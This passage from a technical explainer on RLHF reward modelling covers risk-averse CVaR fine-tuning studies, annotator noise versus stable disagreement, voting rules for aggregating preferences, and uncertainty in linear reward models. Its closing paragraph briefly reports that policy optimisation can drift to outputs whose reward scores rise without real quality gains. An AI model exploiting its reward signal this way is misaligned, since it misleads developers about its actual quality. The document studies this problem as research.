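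Wang and colleagues tested the transform on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's comparison data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they drew 64 outputs per prompt from the model before RLHF and set $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ near the 85th percentile of those outputs' rewards. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference output. They trained policies with a range of penalty strengths and plotted win rates against KL so that the policies could be compared fairly. At a given KL, the log-sigmoid policies won more often, as judged by a larger reward model and by PaLM 2, neither of which had supplied the training reward. However, a win rate measures how often an output beats the one it is compared with, and gives little indication of how bad the failures are.

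The same curvature matters when developers add up rewards for several properties. Suppose one answer beats the reference output 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training favours neither. Summing log-sigmoid rewards instead, with $\beta=1$, makes training favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

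### Risk-Averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, brought CVaR into RLHF. They used two small and already old models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to complete film reviews in a positive tone and continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxic language. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the rewards.

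In each iteration, Risk-Averse RLHF draws a batch of 128 prompts, has the policy complete each one, and scores the completions. Ordinary RLHF updates the policy on the whole batch, but Risk-Averse RLHF eventually trains on only the completions with the lowest rewards. It uses the full batch for the first 30 iterations, so that the policy also learns from successes, and then steadily reduces the share of completions it keeps. The share reaches its target, 40% for film reviews and 20% for Wikipedia comments, only in the last 5% of training.

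The researchers measured the tail on difficult prompts, such as film reviews whose opening words had a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower. On these reviews, GPT-2 scored −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after Risk-Averse RLHF, averaged over three training runs. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The gain on Wikipedia comments, from 1.69 to 2.06, is more convincing because the standard deviations were below 0.06. On web text, the score rose from 2.56 to 2.83.

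Two comparisons, each based on a single run, also include the average over all prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of ordinary text, so lower values are better.

| Task and model | Method | Average reward | Reward on difficult prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | Ordinary RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | Risk-Averse RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
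| Web text, GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | Risk-Averse RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

The average reward rose as well as the tail, which complicates the result. No policy can have a higher average reward than the one that maximises it at the same KL, so the risk-averse policy either moved further from the reference policy or was better optimised. The higher perplexity fits the first explanation, and Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the policy made more aggressive adjustments. In their film-review tests, lowering the target share from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The method also adjusts $\beta$ using only the completions it keeps, so an equal KL target doesn't guarantee an equal KL over all outputs. Some of the improvement on difficult prompts may therefore come from stronger optimisation,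 which ordinary RLHF could match with a smaller $\beta$.

### Hard prompts in the tail

A tail over a batch of prompts differs from a tail over the outputs for one prompt. Suppose outputs for an easy prompt receive rewards of 3 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs for a hard prompt receive −1 or −3. If developers pool all the outputs, the worst half contains only answers to the hard prompt, including the better one. If they take the worst half within each prompt, they get the 1 from the easy prompt and the −3 from the hard one.

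Only the variance within prompts is output variability. The rest of the pooled variance reflects differences in difficulty between prompts, and it would remain even if the policy always gave the same answer to a given prompt.

The algorithm published in Risk-Averse RLHF pools rewards across prompts. It generates one completion for each sampled prompt and keeps the lowest rewards in the whole batch. The film-review runs used 194 iterations of 128 prompts, or 24,832 in all, about one pass through the 25,000 training reviews. With roughly one completion per prompt, the method could not distinguish an unlucky completion from a hard prompt. Pooling suits the aims of Chaudhary and colleagues, who wanted the policy to concentrate on hazardous prompts, and their evaluation also selects difficult prompts. Their results are evidence that the method improves behaviour on hard prompts, but they don't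 show whether it makes a policy's answers to any one prompt more consistent.

Pooling has roughly the effect of showing the policy more hard prompts. With $\alpha=0.4$, a prompt whose completions always fall in the tail counts up to 2.5 times as much as usual. This may suit a developer who cares about the worst conversations across all users, but some prompts score low because no reasonable answer could score well. In one prompt, a reviewer called a film awful and its plot stupid, and the text broke off just as the reviewer turned to the acting. The risk-averse policy continued by calling the acting fantastic, which contradicted the rest of the review but scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the completion from ordinary RLHF.

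The arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards is also a problem when the tail is pooled across prompts. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers score all texts on one scale, so Chaudhary and colleagues could compare rewards across prompts. But with a reward model fitted to comparisons, the overdose might fall outside the pooled tail merely because the headache question has a high zero point. Taking the tail within each prompt avoids this problem, because the zero point shifts all of a prompt's rewards equally.

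### One policy for many risk levels

Risk-Averse RLHF trains a policy for one value of $\alpha$. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that trains one policy for a range of values, so a user can choose $\alpha$ when running the model. It takes the tail over the outputs for each prompt. For each of 8 prompts in a batch, the method draws a value of $\alpha$ and 32 outputs, and a small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for that prompt and $\alpha$. Added parameters, about 1% of the total, adjust weights in the model's attention layers according to the chosen $\alpha$.

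Most of the experiments used Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The researchers trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. For each test prompt, they drew 64 outputs and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$. The table gives results on a safety task, where the score is the negative of a learned harm cost, and on film reviews, where it is the probability that a classifier assigns to a positive tone.

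| Policy | Safety, $\alpha=0.2$ | Safety, $\alpha=0.8$ | Reviews, $\alpha=0.2$ | Reviews, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Single policy for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

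The single policy nearly matched policies trained separately for each tested risk level. Describing the risk level in the prompt, without any training, worked much less well, scoring 0.98 on safety at $\alpha=0.2$. Blending the outputs of two separately trained policies reached 7.20. Liu and colleagues explain that a blend rarely gives an answer that both policies avoid. If a balanced answer has a probability of 1% under both a very cautious policy and a very bold one, an equal blend raises it only to about 5%.

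The evidence in the table for an adjustable risk level is weaker than it first appears. On safety, the more cautious policy, trained at 0.1, did better than the one trained at 0.9 even when tested at 0.8. The same happened on a toxicity task. On reviews, the policy trained at 0.9 was ahead by 0.10 at $\alpha=0.8$, but the standard deviations over five training runs were about 0.25.

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, $G=r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This also poses a theoretical puzzle, because if the policy can assign any probabilities to outputs, the optimal policy is the same as in ordinary RLHF at every risk level. Under that policy, $G$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every output, because the penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward. In the headache example at $\beta=1$, $G$ is 1.57 for the warning signs, the advice to rest and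 the overdose. Since $G$ does not vary, the average of its worst tenth equals its overall average. No policy can do better at any $\alpha$, because CVaR never exceeds the average of $G$, and that average never exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that changing $\alpha$ changed the worst outputs smoothly. The effect must then come from policies that don't reach the exact optimum, and a small network with most of its weights frozen won't reach it. They report similar patterns with models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the effect should fade as training gets closer to the optimum. A developer who wants $\alpha$ to matter at the optimum too can apply CVaR to the reward alone and subtract the KL penalty separately. In the headache example with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the best policy then lists the warning signs more than 99.99% of the time, with a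 KL of 0.69.

Liu and colleagues describe Risk-Averse RLHF as maximising CVaR within each prompt, but its published algorithm pools outputs across the batch. When they trained their own method separately at each risk level, it did better than Risk-Averse RLHF in most cases. They suggest that keeping only the lowest-scoring outputs is a less effective way to optimise CVaR. The difference could equally arise because Risk-Averse RLHF selects those outputs from the whole batch, while their test takes the lowest-scoring outputs within each prompt.

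Because the training reward also supplied the test scores, Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4, to rate safety from 0 to 10. In these ratings, policies trained for one risk level won 49% to 56% of comparisons with the single policy for all levels, which agrees with the small gaps in the table. No people rated the outputs. Liu and colleagues also leave open how a developer should choose $\alpha$, and note that no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing it. Work on energy systems often uses values between 0.1 and 0.01. At 0.01, a test with 64 outputs per prompt would depend only on the worst one.

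## Noise and disagreement among annotators

A split vote can come from annotator noise, from stable disagreement, or from annotators who have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. These cases look identical in a dataset with one anonymous vote per annotator.

Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between the headache answer that lists the warning signs and the one that advises rest. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three extreme scenarios that would all produce this split. The scenarios differ only in what would happen if the developer asked for more judgments.

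| World | Annotators' preferences | Choice changes on a second asking | "No preference", if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Everyone prefers each answer half the time | 50% | 0% |
| Disagreement | Half always prefer one answer, half the other | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden ties | Nobody has a preference, so everyone flips a coin | 50% | 100% |

How a developer should handle disagreement depends on why annotators disagree. If the cause is noise, the developer should average their labels. If annotators have stable, differing preferences, the developer may need to give different users different answers. If most annotators have no preference, the developer might drop the pair or ask them what is wrong with it.

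### What anonymous votes reveal

Saravanan and colleagues give an annotator's true response to a pair the value +1 if she prefers the first answer, −1 if she prefers the second, and 0 otherwise. The 0 covers ties, refusals to judge and answers that she finds impossible to compare. If the form forces a choice, an annotator whose response is 0 flips a fair coin. Let $m_a$ be annotator $a$'s average response over many occasions. Someone who prefers the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10% has $m_a=0.8$. Three numbers describe the pair:

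$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_a[m_a],\qquad \tau=\mathrm{Var}_a(m_a),\qquad \alpha=P(\text{response}=0).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average preference, $\tau$ is persistent disagreement between annotators, and $\alpha$ is the share of hidden ties. Anonymous forced votes reveal only $\mu$, because the probability of a vote for the first answer is $(1+\mu)/2$. A 70 to 30 split therefore gives $\mu=0.4$. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

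$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

$\tau$ is limited because $\tau+\mu^2$ is the average of $m_a^2$, which cannot exceed the share of responses that express a preference. At $\mu=0.4$, hidden ties could make up 0 to 60% of responses. Without ties, $\tau$ could range from 0, if the split is all noise, to 0.84, if it is all stable disagreement.

More votes do not narrow these ranges. Two worlds with the same $\mu$ produce the same distribution of votes at any sample size, so any test for telling them apart from votes alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

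It is a favourable assumption that annotators with no preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tended to pick whichever answer came first, the vote would mix preference with habit, and even $\mu$ would be wrong. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read two responses before choosing, found no bias towards the first or second. It did find that annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often. Reading behaviour may therefore be an easy way to detect indecision, although it can't distinguish a tie from a difficult choice.

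### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeated votes reveal $\tau$. Suppose an annotator judges the same pair twice, and nothing links her two votes except her stable preference. Counting votes as +1 or −1, the average product of her two votes is $m_a^2$, which averages $\mu^2+\tau$ over all annotators. The average product of votes by two different annotators is only $\mu^2$. Two votes differ exactly when their product is −1, so the probabilities of a difference are

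$$D_{\text{diff}}=\frac{1-\mu^2}{2},\qquad D_{\text{same}}=\frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},\qquad\text{which give}\qquad \tau=2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}).$$

If different annotators disagree about a pair 42% of the time and the same annotator disagrees with herself 22% of the time, the variance from persistent disagreement is $2\times(0.42-0.22)=0.40$. A 70 to 30 split produces the 42%, since $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$. The total variance of a vote is $1-\mu^2=0.84$. Persistent disagreement accounts for 0.40 of this, or 48%, and noise and coin flips account for the remaining 0.44.

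Repeating a question cannot separate noise from random choices by annotators who have no preference. Two different populations would produce the rates in the example. In one, five annotators in seven pick the warning signs 90% of the time and the other two pick them 20% of the time. In the other, 48% of annotators always pick the warning signs, 8% always pick rest, and 44% have no preference. An option to abstain distinguishes the two, because nobody in the first population would use it and 44% of the second would. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and an abstain option together determine all three numbers, while either one alone leaves a range of possible values.

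Measuring $\tau$ precisely for a single pair takes many judgments. In the example, even if 100 annotators each judged the pair twice, the standard error would be at least 0.08. However, because the formula is a difference between two rates, a developer can average both rates over many pairs and estimate the average $\tau$ with only a few repeats per pair. Both rates must come from the same pairs, since close pairs produce more of both kinds of inconsistency than easy ones.

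The formula also assumes that the first vote doesn't influence the second. An annotator who remembers her earlier choice and sticks to it will look more consistent than she is, which inflates $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated votes that met its assumptions. They compared two rules for choosing between averaging, personalising and asking further questions. The rule that used 512 anonymous votes per pair performed close to chance, while the rule that also had up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with an abstain option chose reliably.

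Real annotators may differ in how they use an abstain option. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected comparisons of aesthetic quality, reports that annotators' use of the tie option ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. A measured $\alpha$ therefore depends partly on how large a difference each annotator needs before expressing a preference.

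### Repeated labels in practice

Few preference datasets have the same person judge the same outputs twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

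| Strength of first preference | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

A coin flip would give 50%, so the slight preferences contained little stable information, even though a language model had selected the pairs for substantial differences between the answers. But the sample is small, and a change to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. In the main study, 148 of 821 judgements were ties. The formula for $\tau$ can't be applied because each participant judged answers to her own queries and nobody else judged the same pairs.

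The balance between noise and disagreement can be quite different for other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their ratings were stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the order reversed, but different annotators' ratings of overall similarity differed by more than one point in about 22% of comparisons. However, judging similarity probably depends less on a person's values than choosing the better answer does.

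Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had rated an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the cases can't be used to estimate how common such inconsistency is.

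Inconsistency seems to have several causes. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no opinion. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One annotator rated a neutral response about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Averaging a person's answers makes sense for constructed preferences, because someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. It doesn't help when someone has no opinion, for example about a greeting, because there is no preference to recover.

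An annotator's rating can also depend on how a prompt is worded. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the same researchers examined three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

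Annotator noise may not average to zero, in which case it biases estimates as well as making them less precise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings could come from the scale, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators also changes whose views count, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

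### What annotators disagree about

Most measurements cover only agreement between different people. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, pairs of the three annotators agreed on the better response in 49% to 63% of cases, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. Agreement also depends on how close the answers are in quality. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for dementia carers, used a related measure for three raters, which was 0.78 when one system was clearly better and 0.43 when two were close. The raters' written reasons for the close choices showed that they had different priorities.

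*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the causes of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes from two datasets previously public only in aggregated form: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs each scored by three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Kappa, weighted to count large differences more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

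They then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split vote | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
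| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most split votes reflect individual preferences, and that treating them as noise is a mistake. The table supports part of this, since the answers usually differed in ways on which reasonable people could disagree, and errors explain a minority of cases. But a single vote from each annotator can't show whether her preference was stable. Someone might choose the shorter answer because she always prefers short answers, or because she was tired that afternoon, and both would count under "length and detail". The classification is also uncertain, since the three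 researchers who labelled causes agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6).

They also tested how reward models handle pairs on which annotators disagree. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 3 8B to the majority vote for each MultiPref pair. On new pairs, it gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 79% when annotators agreed, 80% when they diverged, and 82% when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual vote lowered the averages for agreed and diverging pairs to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident without learning which pairs were contested. Models that predict a variance for each reward identified contested pairs somewhat better.

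### What more data changes

Adding annotators only makes the estimated vote share more precise. If the true share is 70%, the standard error falls from about 14 percentage points with ten votes to 1.4 with a thousand.

Repeated votes by the same annotator reduce the noise in that person's votes but not the disagreement between annotators. In the worked example, averaging $k$ votes by each annotator leaves a variance of $0.40+0.44/k$, so four votes each would cut the noise from 0.44 to 0.11 and leave the 0.40 unchanged. Repeats are worth the cost only if the developer needs to know why people split. For a developer who only wants the average preference, the money is better spent on votes from more people. A hundred votes from different people estimate the 70% share with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for two votes each from fifty people.

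The benefit of recording the missing context depends on how noisy the votes are. In the population considered here, five annotators in seven pick the warning signs 90% of the time and the others pick them 20% of the time. Anyone who knows only the overall split will always guess the warning signs and be wrong 30% of the time. If the data record which group each annotator belongs to, the error falls to about 13%. The remaining error is noise, and knowing more about each person's stable tastes would not reduce it.

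Several of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found suggest what to record about the user. The user's purpose could settle which reading of an ambiguous prompt applies, while their background and stated preferences could settle how technical and how long the response should be. Noise is harder to trace to an annotator's characteristics. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent they were.

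*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an encouraging but limited example of learning from context. Its reward model receives the user's query, the user's memories and both answers, and weighs features such as the relevance of the memories and any unwarranted personal assumptions. On participants it hadn't seen in training, it predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, while existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Those models also received the memories, so most of the gain must have come from learning how users want an assistant to use the memories.

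Noise limits how far such predictions can improve. Participants with a clear preference chose the same answer again in 73.9% of cases. If that rate is accurate, the repeats were independent, and every choice was equally unstable, no model could predict a single vote correctly more than about 85% of the time. If instead some choices were perfectly stable and the rest were coin flips, the limit would be 74%, close to the 72.8% accuracy already reached. Both limits are rough because they rest on only 46 repeated choices.

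### Choosing between people

Once a developer knows that people disagree, she can't determine whose preference to follow by collecting more data. Suppose the policy can advise rest, advise rest and list warning signs, or tell the user to call a doctor today. Three groups of users assign different numerical values to these answers, and the values are comparable between people.

| | Rest | Rest and warning signs | Call a doctor today |
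|---|---|---|---|
| Wants reassurance (55% of users) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants to know the risks (35%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Takes blood thinners (10%) | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Average reward | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.35 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 55% | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| Lowest reward in any group | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A majority of 55% prefers rest to each of the other answers. Calling a doctor has the highest average reward because it matters so much to the people on blood thinners. Rest with warning signs wins the largest share of comparisons and is best for the worst-off group.

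Standard reward modelling follows the share of comparisons won. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects preferences but is missing from the data. They show that fitting a single reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. If $u(y,z)$ is the value of answer $y$ in hidden context $z$, the average reward and the Borda count can both be written as

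$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_z(u(y,z))\big].$$

For the average reward, $g_z(u)=u$. For the Borda count, $g_z(u)$ is the share of alternatives with a lower value in that context. The reward of 20 for calling a doctor counts no more than a reward of 2 would, because calling a doctor ranks first either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, US federal grants for college. Preference learning gives these students too little weight because their comparisons show that they prefer this information but not how strongly.

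If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the recorded one. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the answers by average win rate, as Borda count does. In the example, the fitted model predicts that 59% of people prefer rest with warning signs to rest alone, but only 45% do. The model cannot match all three vote shares because one of its three rewards is an arbitrary zero point, which leaves only two to adjust.

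The ranking also depends on which answers annotators compare. If the policy had never suggested calling a doctor, they would have compared only the two answers about rest, and the reward model would have put rest alone first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of links between voting theory and machine learning, discusses this and other problems with Borda count, including that it can miss an option that beats every other one head to head. The survey also notes that the analogy is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and changes while developers collect data.

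If developers take the majority vote on each pair before training, a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. Averaging rewards accounts for how strong preferences are, but it requires a way to measure that strength. Comparisons don't measure it, and ratings depend on how people use the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. A simple average of such scores gives more influence to annotators who use the extremes more often.

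*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, as optimising for the worst-served group instead of the average. The paper also discusses minority regret, which is how much a group loses compared with a model aligned to that group alone. The two can favour different answers. In the example, MaxMin-RLHF favours advising rest with warning signs, which gives every group a reward of at least 1, but people on blood thinners lose 19 compared with their best answer. Minimising the largest regret favours advising a call to a doctor, because no group then loses more than 2. Comparing the groups' reward levels, as MaxMin-RLHF does, also requires a common zero point, which comparisons between answers don't provide. Regret doesn't need one because it is a difference within each group, although the groups still need a common scale.

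Any rule that protects a group depends on finding real groups. If developers have only a few votes from each person, the worst-served "group" may just be the people with the noisiest votes. The same danger applies to personalisation, which trains the policy to give each user the answer she prefers. In the example, this would raise the average reward from 2.35, for the best single answer, to 3.8. But it works only if users' preferences are stable and the policy can tell which user it is talking to. It also can't settle disagreements about refusals if the people who want a refusal are worried about what someone else will do with the answer.

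Users do not always prefer answers that draw on personal information. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instructed models to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 41.9%. When the instruction was to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

Ghafouri and colleagues add that stable disagreement may come from the question rather than annotators' values. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could apply her reading consistently, so their differences would contribute to $\tau$ and repeated labeling would not remove them. Clearer instructions would then be a better remedy than three versions of the policy. Detecting the problem requires interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether groups respond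 differently to the same item.

A policy can sometimes avoid choosing a side by asking what the user meant or by covering several readings. Developers often use another language model to judge answers, which may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues used their methods to find the 50 most contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. Annotators could be expected to disagree about whether to comply with 21 of them, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six other cases a model asked for clarification, and its answer lost in five of them.

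Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both be right. Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), even when it does not improve a model's performance. They see it as expressing the diversity of human values, which matters more as language models begin to influence people's decisions and political beliefs. They would recruit annotators who reflect the people a model will serve, publish individual votes, and collect ratings and written judgements as well as comparisons. When a system must give one answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which rule by majority but publish dissenting opinions.

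Their argument supports preserving genuine differences between people, but not an annotator's random ratings of a greeting, and Xu and colleagues accept that separating variation from error is difficult in practice. Publishing individual votes is useful even to someone who sees no intrinsic value in variation, because a developer can later compute a majority or an average from them but can't recover them from a majority label. If the published data also link each annotator's votes and include some repeat votes, other researchers can check how much of the variation is stable.

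## What the reward model does not know

Even if annotators all agreed and never changed their minds, a reward model would misjudge some answers because it learns from a limited set of comparisons. This epistemic uncertainty has three causes: annotators may have compared too few answers of a given kind, the policy may write answers unlike any they compared, or the reward model may be unable to represent the true reward with any parameter values. More comparisons solve the first problem, help with the second only if they include the unfamiliar kind of answer, and do not help with the third.

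### A reward model with two features

In a linear reward model, the effect of data is easy to calculate. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers $z$, called features, and gives it the score $r=\theta^\top z$, the sum of the features weighted by $\theta$. In practice the features are usually a language model's final internal state, which contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two. For an answer about headaches, the first is 1 if the answer lists warning signs, the second is 1 if it takes account of the user's other medicines, and each is otherwise 0.

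Before any comparisons, the developer assumes that each weight is somewhere near zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision. Let $d=z^+-z^-$ be the difference in features between the answer an annotator chose and the one she rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss for her choice is $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top d)$, and its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights is $w\,dd^\top$, where $w=p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the predicted probability of her choice. Second derivatives measure how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, and therefore how firmly the comparison fixes them. Adding up the comparisons and the prior gives

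$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,d_i d_i^\top.$$

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance $H^{-1}$. The score of an answer with features $z$ then has the standard deviation

$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}.$$

Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and annotators make 1,000 comparisons between answers that differ only in whether they list warning signs. If the answers are evenly matched, each comparison has $w=0.25$, and the entry of $H$ for warning signs rises from 1 to 251. The standard deviation of the warning-sign weight falls to $1/\sqrt{251}$, or about 0.06. The entry for medicines stays at 1, as does the standard deviation of the medicines weight. The table, calculated for this reference, adds other sets of evenly matched comparisons.

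| Comparisons | Standard deviation, warning signs | Standard deviation, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 that differ in warning signs only | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 that differ in warning signs only | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1,000 that differ in warning signs only and 10 that differ in medicines only | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 in which one answer has both features and the other has neither | 0.71 | 0.71 |

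Ten comparisons about medicines reduce the uncertainty in scoring answers for the woman on blood thinners more than a million about warning signs. The last row shows a subtler gap in coverage. Both features vary in every comparison, but always together, so the data fix the sum of their weights to within 0.06 and leave their difference with a standard deviation of 1.41. The model can estimate the features' combined effect, but not how much each contributes. Real preference data probably contain many such pairings, since longer answers often contain more useful information too.

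A feature that describes only the prompt, such as whether it is about a headache, has the same value for both answers, so it is always zero in $d$ and no comparison reduces the uncertainty about its weight. The uncertainty $u(z)$ of a single answer therefore includes a part that is irrelevant to which answer is better. A developer who wants to know whether A beats B should calculate $u(z_A-z_B)$ instead.

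The annotators' actual choices have little effect on $H$. They matter only through the weights $w$, which are largest for evenly matched answers and fall to about 0.01 when the model predicts a 99% preference. A thousand such comparisons would leave a standard deviation of 0.30, because nearly unanimous votes show that a gap is large but not exactly how large.

Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* omits the weights from the formula because they change whenever $\theta$ does and would have to be recalculated for every past comparison. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.03 for both kinds of pair, which is half the correct value for evenly matched answers and about a tenth of it for lopsided ones. Widening all the error bars by the same factor therefore can't correct both.

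### How annotator noise sets the pace

Annotators' inconsistency and disagreement determine how many labels a reward model needs. If 70% of people prefer the answer with warning signs, and each vote counts as 1 or 0, a single vote has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}$, or 0.46. Collecting more votes doesn't reduce this aleatoric spread, but it does make the estimated preference rate more precise. The standard error of that estimate is $0.46/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of votes the developer's budget allows, so it falls tenfold, as noted earlier, from 0.145 with 10 votes to 0.0145 with 1,000.

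The estimate of the 0.85 reward gap between the two answers has a standard error of 0.69 with ten votes and 0.07 with a thousand. If the developer only needs to know which answer people prefer, she might want an estimate two standard errors away from an even split. That takes about 21 votes if 70% of people prefer one answer, and about 400 if 55% do.

A reward model doesn't need this many votes on every pair, because it can combine votes on different pairs that share features. But the same arithmetic applies to each feature's weight, and a combination of features that annotators rarely compared remains uncertain however many votes there are in total.

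### Answers unlike the training data

Training the policy tends to create this shortage of data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that optimisation can push the policy towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where scores rise without any improvement in quality.

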